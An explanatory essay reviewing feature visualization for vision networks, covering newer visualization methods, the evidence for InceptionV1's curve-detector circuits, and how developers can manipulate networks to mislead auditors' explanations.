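#### Where guarantees are possible

The plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature, because that is what the gradient measures. A unit's maximum implies much less about the unit's local behavior, only that no nearby image activates it more.

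For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model on many altered copies of the input. To find out whether a feature matters, a user can try n random values within a distance δ of the original. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere in that range, and the model changes no faster than L, the probability of detecting this is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations detect a change in one feature 92 percent of the time. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 evaluations for ten features, and the same calculation gives about 200 million for twenty. Testing every combination of pixels in a photograph this way is impossible.

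For units, a more practical approach is to measure activations on a sample of the images that matter. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) derives guarantees for explanations of this type, which match a neuron to a concept such as "dog" using a probing dataset. It bounds the gap

g = the largest value, over all candidate concepts c, of [similarity of f and c on the probing dataset − true similarity of f and c]

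If the gap is small, a concept that matches the neuron well on the probing dataset also matches it well in general.

This result is compatible with the impossibility theorems because the user sees many of the unit's activations, not only its extremes, and aims to find a concept that fits well overall rather than to predict every activation. As usual with guarantees based on sampling, "in general" means on inputs from the same source as the probing dataset. Probing with ordinary photographs gives no guarantee about how the unit responds to an optimized image, or to a kind of photograph that the sample left out.

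## Newer visualization methods and how they were tested

The theorems limit any method that summarizes a unit in a few images, including new ones. A new method could still produce images that people understand more easily or that a network processes more like photographs. Researchers have proposed several such methods since the negative results of 2020 and 2021.

### Fixing the frequencies

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, stripes of light and dark that differ in width and direction. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its stripes). Fel and colleagues compared the magnitudes in ordinary visualizations of a vision transformer with those in ImageNet photographs and found that fine stripes were much stronger in the visualizations. They did not find this in older networks, which may explain why Olah and colleagues' method works on those networks but fails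 on newer ones.

Their method, MACO (magnitude-constrained optimization), gives every wave its average magnitude in ImageNet photographs and optimizes only the phases:

φ̂ = arg max [ average of a(t(F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ}))) over random transformations t ]

Here r is the fixed magnitudes, φ is the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. Fel and colleagues optimized the phases because people recognize objects mainly by phase. MACO needs only two kinds of random change, added noise and crops that cover a quarter of the image on average.

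The fixed magnitudes are a mild prior. A unit that detects fine, regular stripes would respond most to an image full of them, but an image with average magnitudes can't contain that many. Fel and colleagues concede that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal some features, such as a spurious cue.

#### Automatic scores

Fel and colleagues scored 500 class visualizations automatically. In a ResNet's intermediate layers, MACO's pictures were closer to photographs of their class than the older method's (a distance of 1,248 versus 1,837). MACO's Fréchet inception distance, a common measure of how unrealistic a set of images is, was only 2 to 8 percent lower than the older method's. Six other classifiers recognized the class in 48 to 97 percent of MACO's pictures and 20 to 64 percent of the older method's.

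Such scores depend on who runs the method. When *VITAL* ran MACO as a baseline, a ResNet-50 correctly classified only 29.4 percent of the pictures made for its own class units. At a higher resolution, the figure was 2.1 percent. The networks and settings differed from Fel and colleagues', so the results don't contradict each other. They are still a reason to distrust comparisons in which one team tunes its own method and also runs a rival's.

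#### The test with people

The covering task gives better evidence. Compared with no pictures, MACO's pictures multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.0 or 2.5, depending on whether a mask faded out the parts that the optimization had hardly changed. The older pictures multiplied the odds by only about 1.3. Someone who would score 60 percent without pictures would score 75 to 79 percent with MACO's. The vision transformer was still harder to predict than the two convolutional networks.

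No group saw natural exemplars, so the experiment doesn't show whether MACO beats photographs. All 19 units stood for classes, such as broccoli and cowboy boots. A participant who recognizes broccoli in the picture only has to choose the copy in which the broccoli is visible, and the word "broccoli" would probably have helped just as much. Fel and colleagues also excluded 17 of their 191 participants for scoring significantly below chance. This removes careless people, but would also remove anyone the pictures consistently misled.

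### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* addresses two problems at once. Networks process ordinary visualizations unnaturally, and a single picture per unit can't explain why the unit responds to one particular photograph. The method starts from that photograph, x₀, and looks for

x̂ = arg max [ a(t(x)) − λ · ‖f_ℓ(t(x)) − f_ℓ(t(x₀))‖ ]

where f_ℓ(x) stands for the activations of an early layer and λ sets how strongly the computer penalizes departures from the photograph. The same random crop t applies to both images.

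The researchers measure the difference in an early layer because pixel differences miss patterns. For example, an image with stripes in two similar dark greys lies, pixel by pixel, between two plain images in those shades. But the striped image looks the most different to a person, and the network's early layers also represent it as the most different. A pixel penalty therefore lets faint patterns spread across the background, while a penalty in an early layer keeps the changes mostly on the relevant object.

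The method had given an iguana the features of a school bus, so the researchers added a mask that hides the changes wherever the original photograph hardly activated the unit. They set the mask's scale from many photographs, because a heatmap scaled to its own maximum shows bright spots even when the feature is absent. The mask makes the result depend on a saliency map too, which has its own weaknesses.

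#### A comparison with photographs

The accompanying experiment is unusual in comparing the visualizations with natural exemplars. It used 50 random units from one layer of InceptionV1. For each unit, the researchers used the photograph patch that activated it most as the natural exemplar. They then chose as the target whichever of the 1,000 most strongly activating patches the layer represented most differently from the exemplar.

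Participants had to choose which of two further patches activated the unit. Both were about equally similar to the target in the network's activations, but the unit's activation was zero for one of them. This prevented participants from succeeding by grouping similar objects, a shortcut Colin and colleagues found in the original forced-choice task. People without an explanation performed at chance.

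| Explanation | Average accuracy | Units for which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 17 |
| Strongest natural exemplar | 55.9% | 14 |
| Accentuated target | 58.4% | 22 |

(The last column adds up to more than 50, presumably because of ties.)

After correction for guessing, people knew the answer in about 17 percent of trials with accentuated images and 12 percent with photographs. The paper reports p = 0.021 for the benefit of accentuation but doesn't say which two conditions it compares. Its standard errors, about 5 points each, are what 98 answers to a single question would give, so they probably describe one unit rather than the average over 50. If each of the roughly 98 people per condition answered all 50 trials, the gap between accentuated images and photographs, 2.5 points before the correction, would give a p-value close to the reported one.

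Even so, accentuation's advantage is small, and the experiment's design favours it. The photographic explanation was a single patch, and the researchers deliberately chose a target unlike it. Someone with access to the dataset could look at several strongly activating patches that resemble the target. This might well match or beat accentuation, since Borowski and colleagues' participants gained a lot from seeing nine photographs instead of one.

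### Matching the statistics of photographs

*VITAL* presents a method meant to remove repeated patterns and irrelevant features from visualizations, especially in large networks. The method adjusts an image until the activations inside the network have the same distribution as they do for a set of reference photographs, rather than maximizing the activation. The main experiments use 50 references. For a class unit, these are random photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the patches that activate it most.

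For each channel, the computer sorts the activations at all positions from lowest to highest, for the new image and for the references, and averages the sorted lists of the references. It then reduces

loss = average of (z₍ₖ₎ − r₍ₖ₎)² over all ranks k

where z₍ₖ₎ is the new image's k-th lowest activation and r₍ₖ₎ the reference average at that rank. Suppose a channel has four positions and the reference values are 0, 0, 1 and 9, because a dog's eye usually appears once. An image covered in eyes might give 8, 8, 9 and 9, and its loss would be (64 + 64 + 64 + 0) / 4 = 48. To lower the loss, the computer has to remove the extra eyes. Since sorting discards the positions, the result can still have the right parts in the wrong places, and the researchers report unrealistic structure in a picture of a Persian cat.

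For hidden units, the method multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much that activation contributed to the unit's output. This should keep grass out of the visualization of a unit that detects beaks, even if most of the reference images contain grass.

#### What its scores mean

Four of the five networks assigned more than 99 percent of the new class pictures to the right class, and the fifth assigned 89.6 percent correctly. A separate CLIP network recognized 66.6 percent of the new pictures made for ResNet-50, close to its 69.1 percent for real photographs. It recognized 12.9 percent of MACO's pictures and 6.7 percent of the older method's.

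The first result is almost guaranteed, because the method copies the activations that photographs of the class produce in late layers. When the researchers added 20 photographs from outside the class to the references, the ResNet-50 still assigned 99.9 percent of the generated pictures to the right class, although CLIP's recognition fell to 47.3 percent. A picture can therefore contain the wrong things and still get a high score from the network under study.

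For 90 hidden units of ResNet-50, the researchers estimated the probability that a synthetic image activates the unit more strongly than one of the 50 photographs that activate it most. The probability was 0.56 for their own method, 0.31 for the older one and 0.26 for MACO. On InceptionV1, the older method's images had produced far higher activations than the top photographs, so its low figure here suggests that it was poorly adapted to ResNet-50 and is therefore a weak baseline.

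#### What people made of the pictures

In one study, 58 people rated pictures from 1 to 5 and described some in their own words. They gave the new pictures many more high ratings, and their descriptions of these pictures were closer to the true class names. For hidden units, however, they rated how well a picture matched the patches that activate the unit most. The new method builds its pictures from such patches, so they should score well whether or not they explain anything else about the unit.

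A second study gave 42 people the covering task for four class units and nine hidden units. On the hidden units, they were right 95.2 percent of the time with the new pictures (120 of 126 answers), 88.9 percent with MACO (112) and 87.3 percent with the older method (110). The lead over MACO is only eight answers, so it could be luck. The paper gives no score for people without pictures. In Fel and colleagues' pilot, people without pictures scored 83 percent on class units.

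| Method | Human test | New pictures | Older synthetic pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | covering task, class units | odds 2.0 to 2.5 times those without pictures | 1.3 times | not tested |
| Feature accentuation | choice between two similar patches, hidden units | 58.4% | not tested | 55.9% |
| *VITAL* | covering task, hidden units | 95.2% | 87.3% | not tested |

### Image generators as priors

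Other researchers get natural pictures from a model that already knows how to draw. If G is a generator that turns a description t into an image, the computer searches the descriptions instead of the pixels:

t̂ = arg max a(G(t))

*Diffexplainer* (2024) and *DEXTER* (2025) both do this with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise in stages. They leave the generator unchanged and optimize the prompt that controls it. The prompt need not be ordinary language, because the computer adjusts the numbers that the generator would translate a text into.

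*DiG-IN* (2023) starts its search from a named object. For each object in a list, the generator makes eight images from a prompt such as "a photograph of a" followed by the name, and the search starts from the object whose images activate the unit most on average. Optimization then raises the unit's activation further. The researchers compare the result with the training photographs that activate the unit most and with images generated from the prompt alone. They argue that prompts alone are much less accurate for highly specialized units. The method is designed to show one concept per unit, so a polysemantic unit would still appear to have a single meaning.

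The comparison with the prompt alone matters because a generator asked for a spaniel will add a lawn, a collar and daylight without any influence from the unit. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune shared Olah and colleagues' concern about strong priors. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, they report that they checked one of their own generators and were surprised that it could also produce blurry and cut-up images. The generator was therefore less restrictive than they had feared, but the details in any given picture may still come from the generator rather than the network.

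### The price of a natural picture

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers a way to make this trade-off precise. It describes a visualization as a distribution q over images instead of a single image. The images should activate the unit, and q should stay close to the distribution p of natural images:

minimize KL(q‖p), subject to: average of a(x) under q ≥ m

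KL measures how far q departs from p, and m is the activation the images must reach on average. By a standard result, the solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · e^{λa(x)}

where λ grows with m. Suppose a unit responds to dogs with an activation of 5 and to a certain noise pattern with 50. Dogs on grass make up 9 percent of natural images, dogs on a beach 1 percent, and the noise pattern one in a billion. With λ = 0.3, the noise is less than a hundredth as likely as a dog on grass. With λ = 0.5, it is more than 60 times as likely. A slightly stronger push for activation therefore turns readable pictures into noise.

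At either setting, dogs on grass remain nine times as common as dogs on a beach. The unit responds equally to both, so the ratio comes from the prior and no choice of λ can change it. A viewer who saw ten samples would probably conclude that the unit responds more strongly to grass.

The paper also considers a stricter version, in which every image must reach the activation m. The distribution closest to p is then p restricted to the images that reach m. These are natural exemplars, so under this definition the ideal visualization method would just produce more photographs like those a researcher can already find in a large dataset.

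Measurements on real networks show a similar trade-off between activation and naturalness. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's mask, crops and noise, the average class score of the pictures rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the pictures became less similar to photographs. A poor method still leaves room to improve both. The complete version of MACO had a higher class score than the older method (5.1 compared with 3.2), and its pictures were more natural.

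*VITAL* describes a trade-off between readability and faithfulness in its pictures of a mushroom class. Without the relevance weights, the picture shows a whole mushroom. With them, it shows little more than the cap and the colour of the spores, which the classifier appears to use. Someone rating the two pictures by how well they match the class name would probably prefer the whole mushroom, even though it is less faithful to the classifier.

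### Can synthetic images show what photographs cannot?

The original argument for optimization was that it separates what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. None of these human tests measures that directly. A direct test would show people an explanation of the fur unit and ask whether a dog on a beach or an empty lawn would activate it more. People who had seen nine photographs of dogs on grass and wrongly concluded that the unit responds to grass would often choose the lawn, and a good synthetic image should prevent this. I think this would be a better use of participants than another round of ratings, because it would test the one advantage that photographs lack by default.

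Synthetic images might also help with units that respond to several things. *VITAL* made separate pictures for the different meanings of a unit, such as "burrito" and "dog body" for one channel of ResNet-50, where MACO had produced a single picture. But it first grouped the photograph patches that activated the unit most strongly, so the two meanings were already visible in the photographs.

The case for optimization is strongest when no available photograph contains what the unit detects. This is true of silent units, but they play no part in classifying the training photographs. Hidden triggers are a more useful example. Someone can train a network to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain pattern appears, and an inspector whose photographs lack the pattern won't find it among the natural exemplars.

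*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) tested visualization methods on networks with such planted triggers. In it, 100 people tried to identify the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. The right answer was known and didn't depend on how natural the pictures looked.

One entry, Tagade and Rumbelow's Prototype Generation, used only weak priors, in the hope of producing images that the network processes naturally. They found that maximizing the class score tended to hide the trigger behind the stronger natural features of the class, so they switched to an objective that uses cosine similarity, which ignores the overall strength of the activations. They expected that a network with many natural features for the target class would require larger batches of images and careful tuning of the diversity term, which could make the method hard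 to use for finding triggers at scale.

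## What the results mean for the circuits described in InceptionV1

The circuits programme, which tries to explain how InceptionV1 works unit by unit and weight by weight, relies heavily on feature visualizations. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called deliberately speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, which are units or directions that respond to something people can describe. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits, small parts of a network that carry out understandable computations. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

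To interpret a weight between two units, we need to know what the units respond to. *Visualizing Weights* therefore often labels units with their feature visualizations. For example, a unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1 has positive weights from window units at the top of its field of view and from wheel units at the bottom, which suggests that it detects cars. If the labels "window" and "wheel" are wrong, the explanation of the car unit is also wrong.

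### Seven arguments for curve detectors

The best-supported case is a family of ten units in the second of InceptionV1's nine blocks. Each responds to curves in a particular orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent months studying them for *Curve Detectors* (2020). *Zoom In* lists seven arguments that the units detect curves, and the results that cast doubt on feature visualizations affect some much more than others.

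#### Optimized images

Activation maximization produces curves for these units every time, even when a diversity term pushes the images to differ. Olah and colleagues say this establishes a causal link, because everything in the image is there to raise the activation.

All the criticisms are relevant to the argument for the circuits in InceptionV1. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that people predicted the effect of covering part of a photograph no better with optimized images than with natural exemplars. The manipulated networks show that a visualization can misrepresent what a unit responds to, although nobody has suggested that anyone tampered with InceptionV1. The pathway check is less direct evidence because Geirhos and colleagues ran it on class units, not curve detectors.

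The pictures also contain small lines perpendicular to the curve, which Cammarata and colleagues call combing. The lines raise the activation slightly, but the researchers don't know why. Combing might come from wheel spokes or clock markings in the training photographs, or be a by-product of how the network detects curves. As with the affine units in the theorems, the picture shows both the main cause of activation and a minor one, but not which matters more.

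#### Photographs and drawings

The second argument is that the photographs that activate the units most contain curves in the expected orientation. This argument doesn't depend on optimized images, but top photographs can also mislead. Many of the top photographs for the unit that Cammarata and colleagues studied most closely show clocks, so a viewer might mistake the unit for a clock detector.

They also worried that the unit might behave differently at lower activations, so they sampled photographs from its whole range of activations. Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way. Photographs that activated the unit strongly almost always showed a curve, and imperfect curves activated it more weakly.

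However, strong activations are rare, and most of the photographs labelled as curves activated the unit weakly or not at all. The researchers blame this partly on labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. They also estimated how much each level of activation contributes to the unit's average output:

contribution of activation a = a · p(a)

where p(a) is how often that activation occurs. An activation of 10 that occurs 100 times as often as an activation of 1,000 therefore contributes equally. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of the unit's output.

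Cammarata and colleagues attribute the remainder to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. To support this, they multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to the curve unit, then optimized an image to show the pattern that contributed to the unit's activation. Many photographs without an obvious curve turned out to contain a subtle one. But this check also uses feature visualization, so it is weaker evidence than the blind labels.

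In the third argument, the researchers drew curves of different orientations and curvatures and measured how the units responded. Some drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The criticisms of feature visualization don't affect this experiment, since it needs no optimized images. Like optimized images, the drawings differ from the training photographs, but the results agree with those for photographs.

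Tiny changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature sometimes changed the activation greatly, so the researchers concluded that the units are fragile.

For the fourth argument, the researchers rotated photographs that strongly activate a curve detector. As one unit's activation fell, the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose. Together the units cover most orientations, and other units that respond to two orientations help fill the gaps. The criticisms of optimized images don't apply here either.

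#### Weights

The fifth argument is about how the network builds the curve detectors. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each one to simpler curve detectors in the previous block. The positive weights form the shape of the curve when the simpler detector has the same orientation, and the weights along the curve are negative when it has the opposite orientation. The grid is slightly simplified because it combines two layers of weights and ignores the step between them that sets negative values to zero.

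Feature visualizations are convenient but not essential for studying curve detectors. These units are only a few layers from the input, so researchers can trace each connection back to the first layer, whose weights apply directly to pixels. Deeper circuits have much longer chains of connections, and misnaming one unit can affect the interpretation of everything after it.

The sixth argument, that later units use curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, depends more on pictures. The weights show which later units receive the curve detectors' output, but researchers have to establish separately that those units detect spirals, for example. If they use a visualization to do this, the doubts about visualizations apply to this argument too.

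For the seventh, the researchers wrote an artificial version of the curve detectors. In his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, ending in curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the artificial units respond to drawn curves much as the originals do, across a range of orientations and radii.

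The results on visualizations don't affect this argument, even if pictures gave the researchers their first ideas. If they had misunderstood how the weights detect curves, their replacement would probably have failed. Its success shows that the algorithm they describe is enough to detect curves, but the original units may also do other things.

### Where critics and defenders differ

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to generate hypotheses but not to confirm them. The circuits researchers had been similarly cautious since *Feature Visualization* in 2017. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues compare a unit's picture to a variable name in a computer program. The picture is easier to remember than a number but doesn't capture everything the unit does.

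These statements predate most of the critical experiments, so they don't respond to them. Olah and others did comment on the forced-choice study by Borowski and colleagues, and their comments led to the covering experiment. *Zoom In* contains a possible defence against the human studies. It distinguishes user studies, which measure whether a method is useful, from natural science, which tests whether a claim about the network is true. On this view, if measurements show that a unit detects curves, it doesn't matter whether online workers can tell this from a picture.

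This is a good defence of the curve detectors, but it doesn't help with units that researchers know mainly from pictures, because someone still has to interpret the pictures. Cammarata and colleagues call reading visualizations "a bit of a skill", but in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, people with experience of them had no consistent advantage.

The circuits researchers also sometimes used pictures to confirm what a unit detects. In his talk, Olah asks how anyone could know that a unit whose top photographs show dog heads isn't just a snout detector, and answers that the visualization confirms a combination of snout, eyes and fur. For a similar unit, *Zoom In* calls a visualization together with top photographs "already quite a strong argument".

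The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a feature visualization and some top photographs are enough to show what a unit does. The human studies with less extreme photographs suggest that these often aren't enough, because they cover only the top of the unit's activation range. Cammarata and colleagues' own work supports the critics, because they sampled the whole range to rule out other behaviour.

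Few units have received that much attention. In 2020, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units "quite well", including about 80 percent of those in early vision. The overview covers 1,056 early units, so more than 2,000 of the 3,000 would be in later layers. According to the overview, many units received only a few minutes of study, while others got whole articles.

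### Circuits in manipulated networks

A manipulator can also change which weights appear to matter. Nanfack and colleagues studied circuits found with a 2022 method by Hamblin and colleagues, the same one that had undone their own manipulation. It keeps only the small groups of weights, called kernels, that score highest for their influence on the chosen unit's activation a:

score = average of |w · ∂a/∂w| over the weights w in the kernel

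The remaining kernels form the unit's circuit.

Their manipulation of top photographs and synthetic images left these circuits largely intact. In AlexNet, they displayed the four most important channels per layer for one altered unit, and at least half were the same as before. For ten units, the kernel rankings also remained strongly correlated with the originals. In this case, the circuit revealed more about the original unit than the manipulated images did.

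In a second manipulation, they tried to change the circuit itself. They retrained AlexNet to preserve a unit's visualization while lowering the ranks of the kernels that had mattered most, and did this separately for ten units in each of the last three convolutional layers. The network's accuracy hardly changed, but the new kernel rankings correlated only weakly with the old ones, except in the unit's own layer.

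One circuit originally seemed to detect round objects with a vertical axis. After the manipulation, it contained mostly different channels, yet the researchers found both versions plausible from the pictures. The visual plausibility of a circuit diagram is therefore weak evidence that it is the only explanation, or the right one.

The new circuit isn't necessarily false, because retraining changed the weights and the network may really compute the activation differently now. When the researchers kept more than half of the weights, the altered circuits reproduced the unit's activations about as well as circuits from the original network did. This test is lenient because most of the network was still there. Manipulating several circuits at once worked less well unless the network lost accuracy.

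These results concern AlexNet and ResNet-50, and circuits that a program selected by scoring weights. They don't undermine the hand-traced curve circuit, which describes the weights of one particular network and has a working replacement. They more strongly challenge the idea that networks with the same behaviour must have the same circuits. But the researchers deliberately trained the networks to differ, so the results don't show how often such differences arise naturally.

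*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) compared the original network with a version in Lucent, a popular visualization library, and found small differences in the normalization layers, which rescale activations. These differences significantly changed the network's behaviour, so anyone checking the published circuits has to make sure they have the same network.

### Newer standards for evidence

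*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on the internal mechanisms of networks and credits the circuits programme with laying the field's modern foundations. It notes recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims, and proposes a common framework for evaluating them. The risks it lists include false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding. The survey focuses on transformers and treats transfer to other architectures as an open problem.

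Some recent work on vision networks tests circuits by measuring their performance, which doesn't require anyone to interpret a picture. Andrade (2025) extracted a sparse circuit for each class unit and tested it on 30 new photographs per category. The circuits averaged 47.5 percent accuracy, compared with 52.3 percent for the full network.

Good performance doesn't prove that a circuit works like the original, though. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports the network's accuracy with an extracted circuit in place of a class unit. A median of 5 percent of the connections was enough for 85 percent of the original score. With about 13 percent, the median score peaked at 188 percent of the original. The researchers suspect that pruning removes inhibition that the full network uses to settle competition between pathways. If so, the pruned circuit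 does better partly because it leaves out something the network does.

### Which claims survive without the pictures

The table sorts the main claims by the evidence that remains if one sets optimized images aside.

| Claim about InceptionV1 | Remaining evidence | How well the claim stands |
|---|---|---|
| Ten units detect curves | Drawings, rotated photographs, blind labels | Well |
| Simpler line and curve units build them | Weights traced to pixels, hand-written replacement | Well |
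| Fifteen early units detect fine patterns on one side and coarse patterns on the other | Photographs and similar tests with drawings | Probably well |
| Separate pathways detect dog heads facing left and right | Weights, and an experiment that removed one unit | The unit's effect stands, but its exact meaning is less certain |
| A car unit combines wheels and windows | Weights and photographs | The layout stands if the labels are right |
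| Most other units mean what their labels suggest | Mainly top photographs | As hypotheses |
| Other networks contain the same circuits | Similar early features in a few networks | Unproven |

Nobody had expected the fine-and-coarse units. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes how researchers found them while systematically characterizing the early layers, and *Zoom In* says that versions of all seven arguments about curve detectors apply to them. Pictures can be valuable for finding unexpected units like these, even if they can't establish what a unit does.

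The dog-head case shows how further evidence can support a claim about a deeper unit. When Olah's team removed the unit for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right. Olah's slides give no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. The unit therefore matters for classifying such animals, but it might respond to a right-facing snout rather than to the whole head.

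Polysemantic units are harder to test this way. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected units each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. For a unit with one apparent meaning, such as a dog-head detector, they suggest rendering dog heads from a 3D model at different angles. These images would test the unit as the drawings tested the curve detectors, but they take more work than drawn curves, and researchers would need a new set for each kind of object.

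## What an auditor can conclude when the developer controls the network

The researchers who traced the curve circuits had no reason to suspect that anyone had tampered with InceptionV1, but an auditor can't assume that a network is untampered. A company that gives a network it trained to a regulator or another outsider has something to gain from a good result, and it chose every weight that shapes the auditor's feature visualizations.

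*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers can back up their claims, predicts that interpretability will become a key part of audits wherever AI can harm people's rights or welfare. Geirhos and colleagues cite this report, and the survey in which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune recommended feature visualizations for testbeds, as proposals to audit with the method. But the report's section on interpretability doesn't single out feature visualization, and it warns that misleading explanations could create "unjustified trust". Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the method is not reliable enough for auditors who did not train the network.

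### The assumptions behind the advice

Geirhos and colleagues consider a scenario in which the developer can change the network in any way and knows the auditor's method, but can't influence the method's settings or its random starting point. They say they don't know whether this scenario will ever be realistic.

A developer who can change the weights after the inspection can pass with one network and deploy another, so the auditor also has to check that the deployed network is the one inspected.

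The data an auditor holds matter as much as the method. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, describe a regulator who examines a network that predicts people's incomes. The regulator can test its accuracy on a separate set of records, but relies on an explanation method to check whether it uses race. A lazy developer who discovers such a bias manipulates the network to change the explanation instead of removing the bias. Heo and colleagues argue that the regulator can't detect this without the original network or the training data, which developers usually keep private.

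Finally, the value of a reassuring picture depends on how likely the developer is to have faked it. In terms of odds,

odds of a flaw after a clean picture = odds before × P(clean picture | flaw) / P(clean picture | no flaw)

Suppose one network in ten has a certain flaw, networks without it always give a clean picture, and an honest developer's flawed network gives one 20 percent of the time. A clean picture then lowers the probability of a flaw from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If half the developers with flawed networks would fake the picture successfully, a clean picture lowers the probability only to about 6 percent. If all of them would, the probability stays at 10 percent, so the auditor learns nothing from the picture.

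A developer has reason to fake a reassuring picture but not an incriminating one, so an incriminating picture gives the auditor something to investigate. It is not proof, because networks that haven't been manipulated can also produce misleading pictures.

### Misleading saliency maps and attributions

Researchers showed that developers could manipulate explanations of single decisions several years before anyone showed this for feature visualizations. Heo and colleagues retrained three ImageNet classifiers to give false saliency maps. In one version, the maps marked the border of every image, wherever the object was. In another, the maps for an elephant and a fire engine in the same picture were swapped. The networks lost about 2 percentage points of top-1 accuracy and 1 point of top-5 accuracy. An auditor who had never seen the original network would have no reason to notice this loss.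 One of the methods Heo and colleagues fooled, GradCAM, had passed an earlier sanity check, which tested whether its maps changed when researchers randomized the network's weights or the training labels.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) studies the case where an auditor can submit inputs and read the answers but can't see the weights. LIME and SHAP rely on altered inputs that rarely look like real records, so a classifier can treat the two differently, much as the fooling circuit does with photographs and optimized images. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that judged people by race alone, or by gender alone, on real data about criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants. They report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP never flagged the decisive feature as important.

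#### Why so much freedom is left

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain mathematically why such manipulation is possible. Their theorem assumes that real data vary in only d of the D directions in which an input could change. For any classifier, there is then another that gives the same output on all real data but whose gradient explanation comes close to any target the developer chooses:

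average squared difference from the target ≤ d/D

with explanations scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If photographs varied in 1,000 of 150,000 directions, the difference would be at most 1/150. Training on real data determines the classifier's slope only along the directions in which the data vary, and the developer can choose the rest. Real photographs may fit the assumption only roughly, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining can find the second classifier. In practice, Anders and colleagues came close by retraining.

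Their simplest example is a bank that decides on loans with a weighted sum of gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the bank discriminates heavily against women, and anyone who looks at the weights can see it. The bank then adds the tax each applicant paid, which is always 40 percent of income. Since 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the sum without changing a single decision. The gradient explanation is simply the list of weights:

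| Feature | Original weight | After the change | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Income | 0.1 | 400.1 | 0.09 |
| Tax | none | −1,000 | 0.03 |

After the change, gender looks negligible beside income and tax. The last column shows the result of Anders and colleagues' proposed remedy, which keeps only the part of the explanation along directions in which real data vary. This removes the large weights on income and tax, which cancel out for every real applicant, and gender dominates again. The remedy works here because the auditor knows that tax is 40 percent of income. For photographs, nobody can write down the corresponding rules, so the auditor has to estimate them from data.

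The theorem concerns explanations that use gradients at real inputs. Feature visualization is more exposed, because its search rarely comes near real data.

#### Explanations chosen by the developer

A developer may not need to change the network to mislead an auditor. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes an algorithm that searches for short rule lists that closely reproduce a model's decisions and also satisfy a fairness criterion. The developer can then present such a list as the reason for the decisions, although the model may have used something else. This only works if the auditor accepts the developer's explanation. An auditor who produces the explanation independently avoids this problem, but a manipulated network could still mislead them.

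### What could restore trust

#### Several methods

Geirhos and colleagues recommend always combining visualizations with other methods, such as natural exemplars, but note that these can be manipulated too. Adding methods helps less if they fail for the same reason. When Heo and colleagues retrained a network to fool one saliency method, others often gave false maps as well. An auditor could easily mistake agreement among three saliency methods for independent confirmation.

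Methods that use different kinds of input are more likely to give conflicting results when something is wrong, so comparing a unit's synthetic image with its top photographs exposes several of the known manipulations. It does not expose the one in which Nanfack and colleagues changed both. An auditor can therefore make deception harder by adding checks, but cannot rule it out.

#### Undisclosed settings

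An auditor might keep the number of steps, the transformations and the starting image secret. An unexpected starting image could defeat the method of Bareeva and colleagues, which relies on the developer knowing roughly where the search begins. Secrecy seems to help less against the fooling circuit and the silent units, which still worked after some changes to the settings.

Keeping the settings secret also makes an audit harder to check. A developer can't reproduce an unfavourable picture without knowing the settings, and can fairly object that the auditor may have chosen them to produce it. The auditor could avoid both problems by drawing the settings at random during the inspection and publishing them afterwards.

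#### The auditor's own data

In the examples of bias, the most effective check is to compare the classifier's decisions across groups, without using an explanation. The biased classifier that Slack and colleagues built for criminal defendants gave one label to every African-American defendant and the other to everyone else. An auditor who sorted its decisions on real defendants by race would have seen this immediately. The manipulation can't hide the pattern, because its purpose is to keep the biased decisions on real people.

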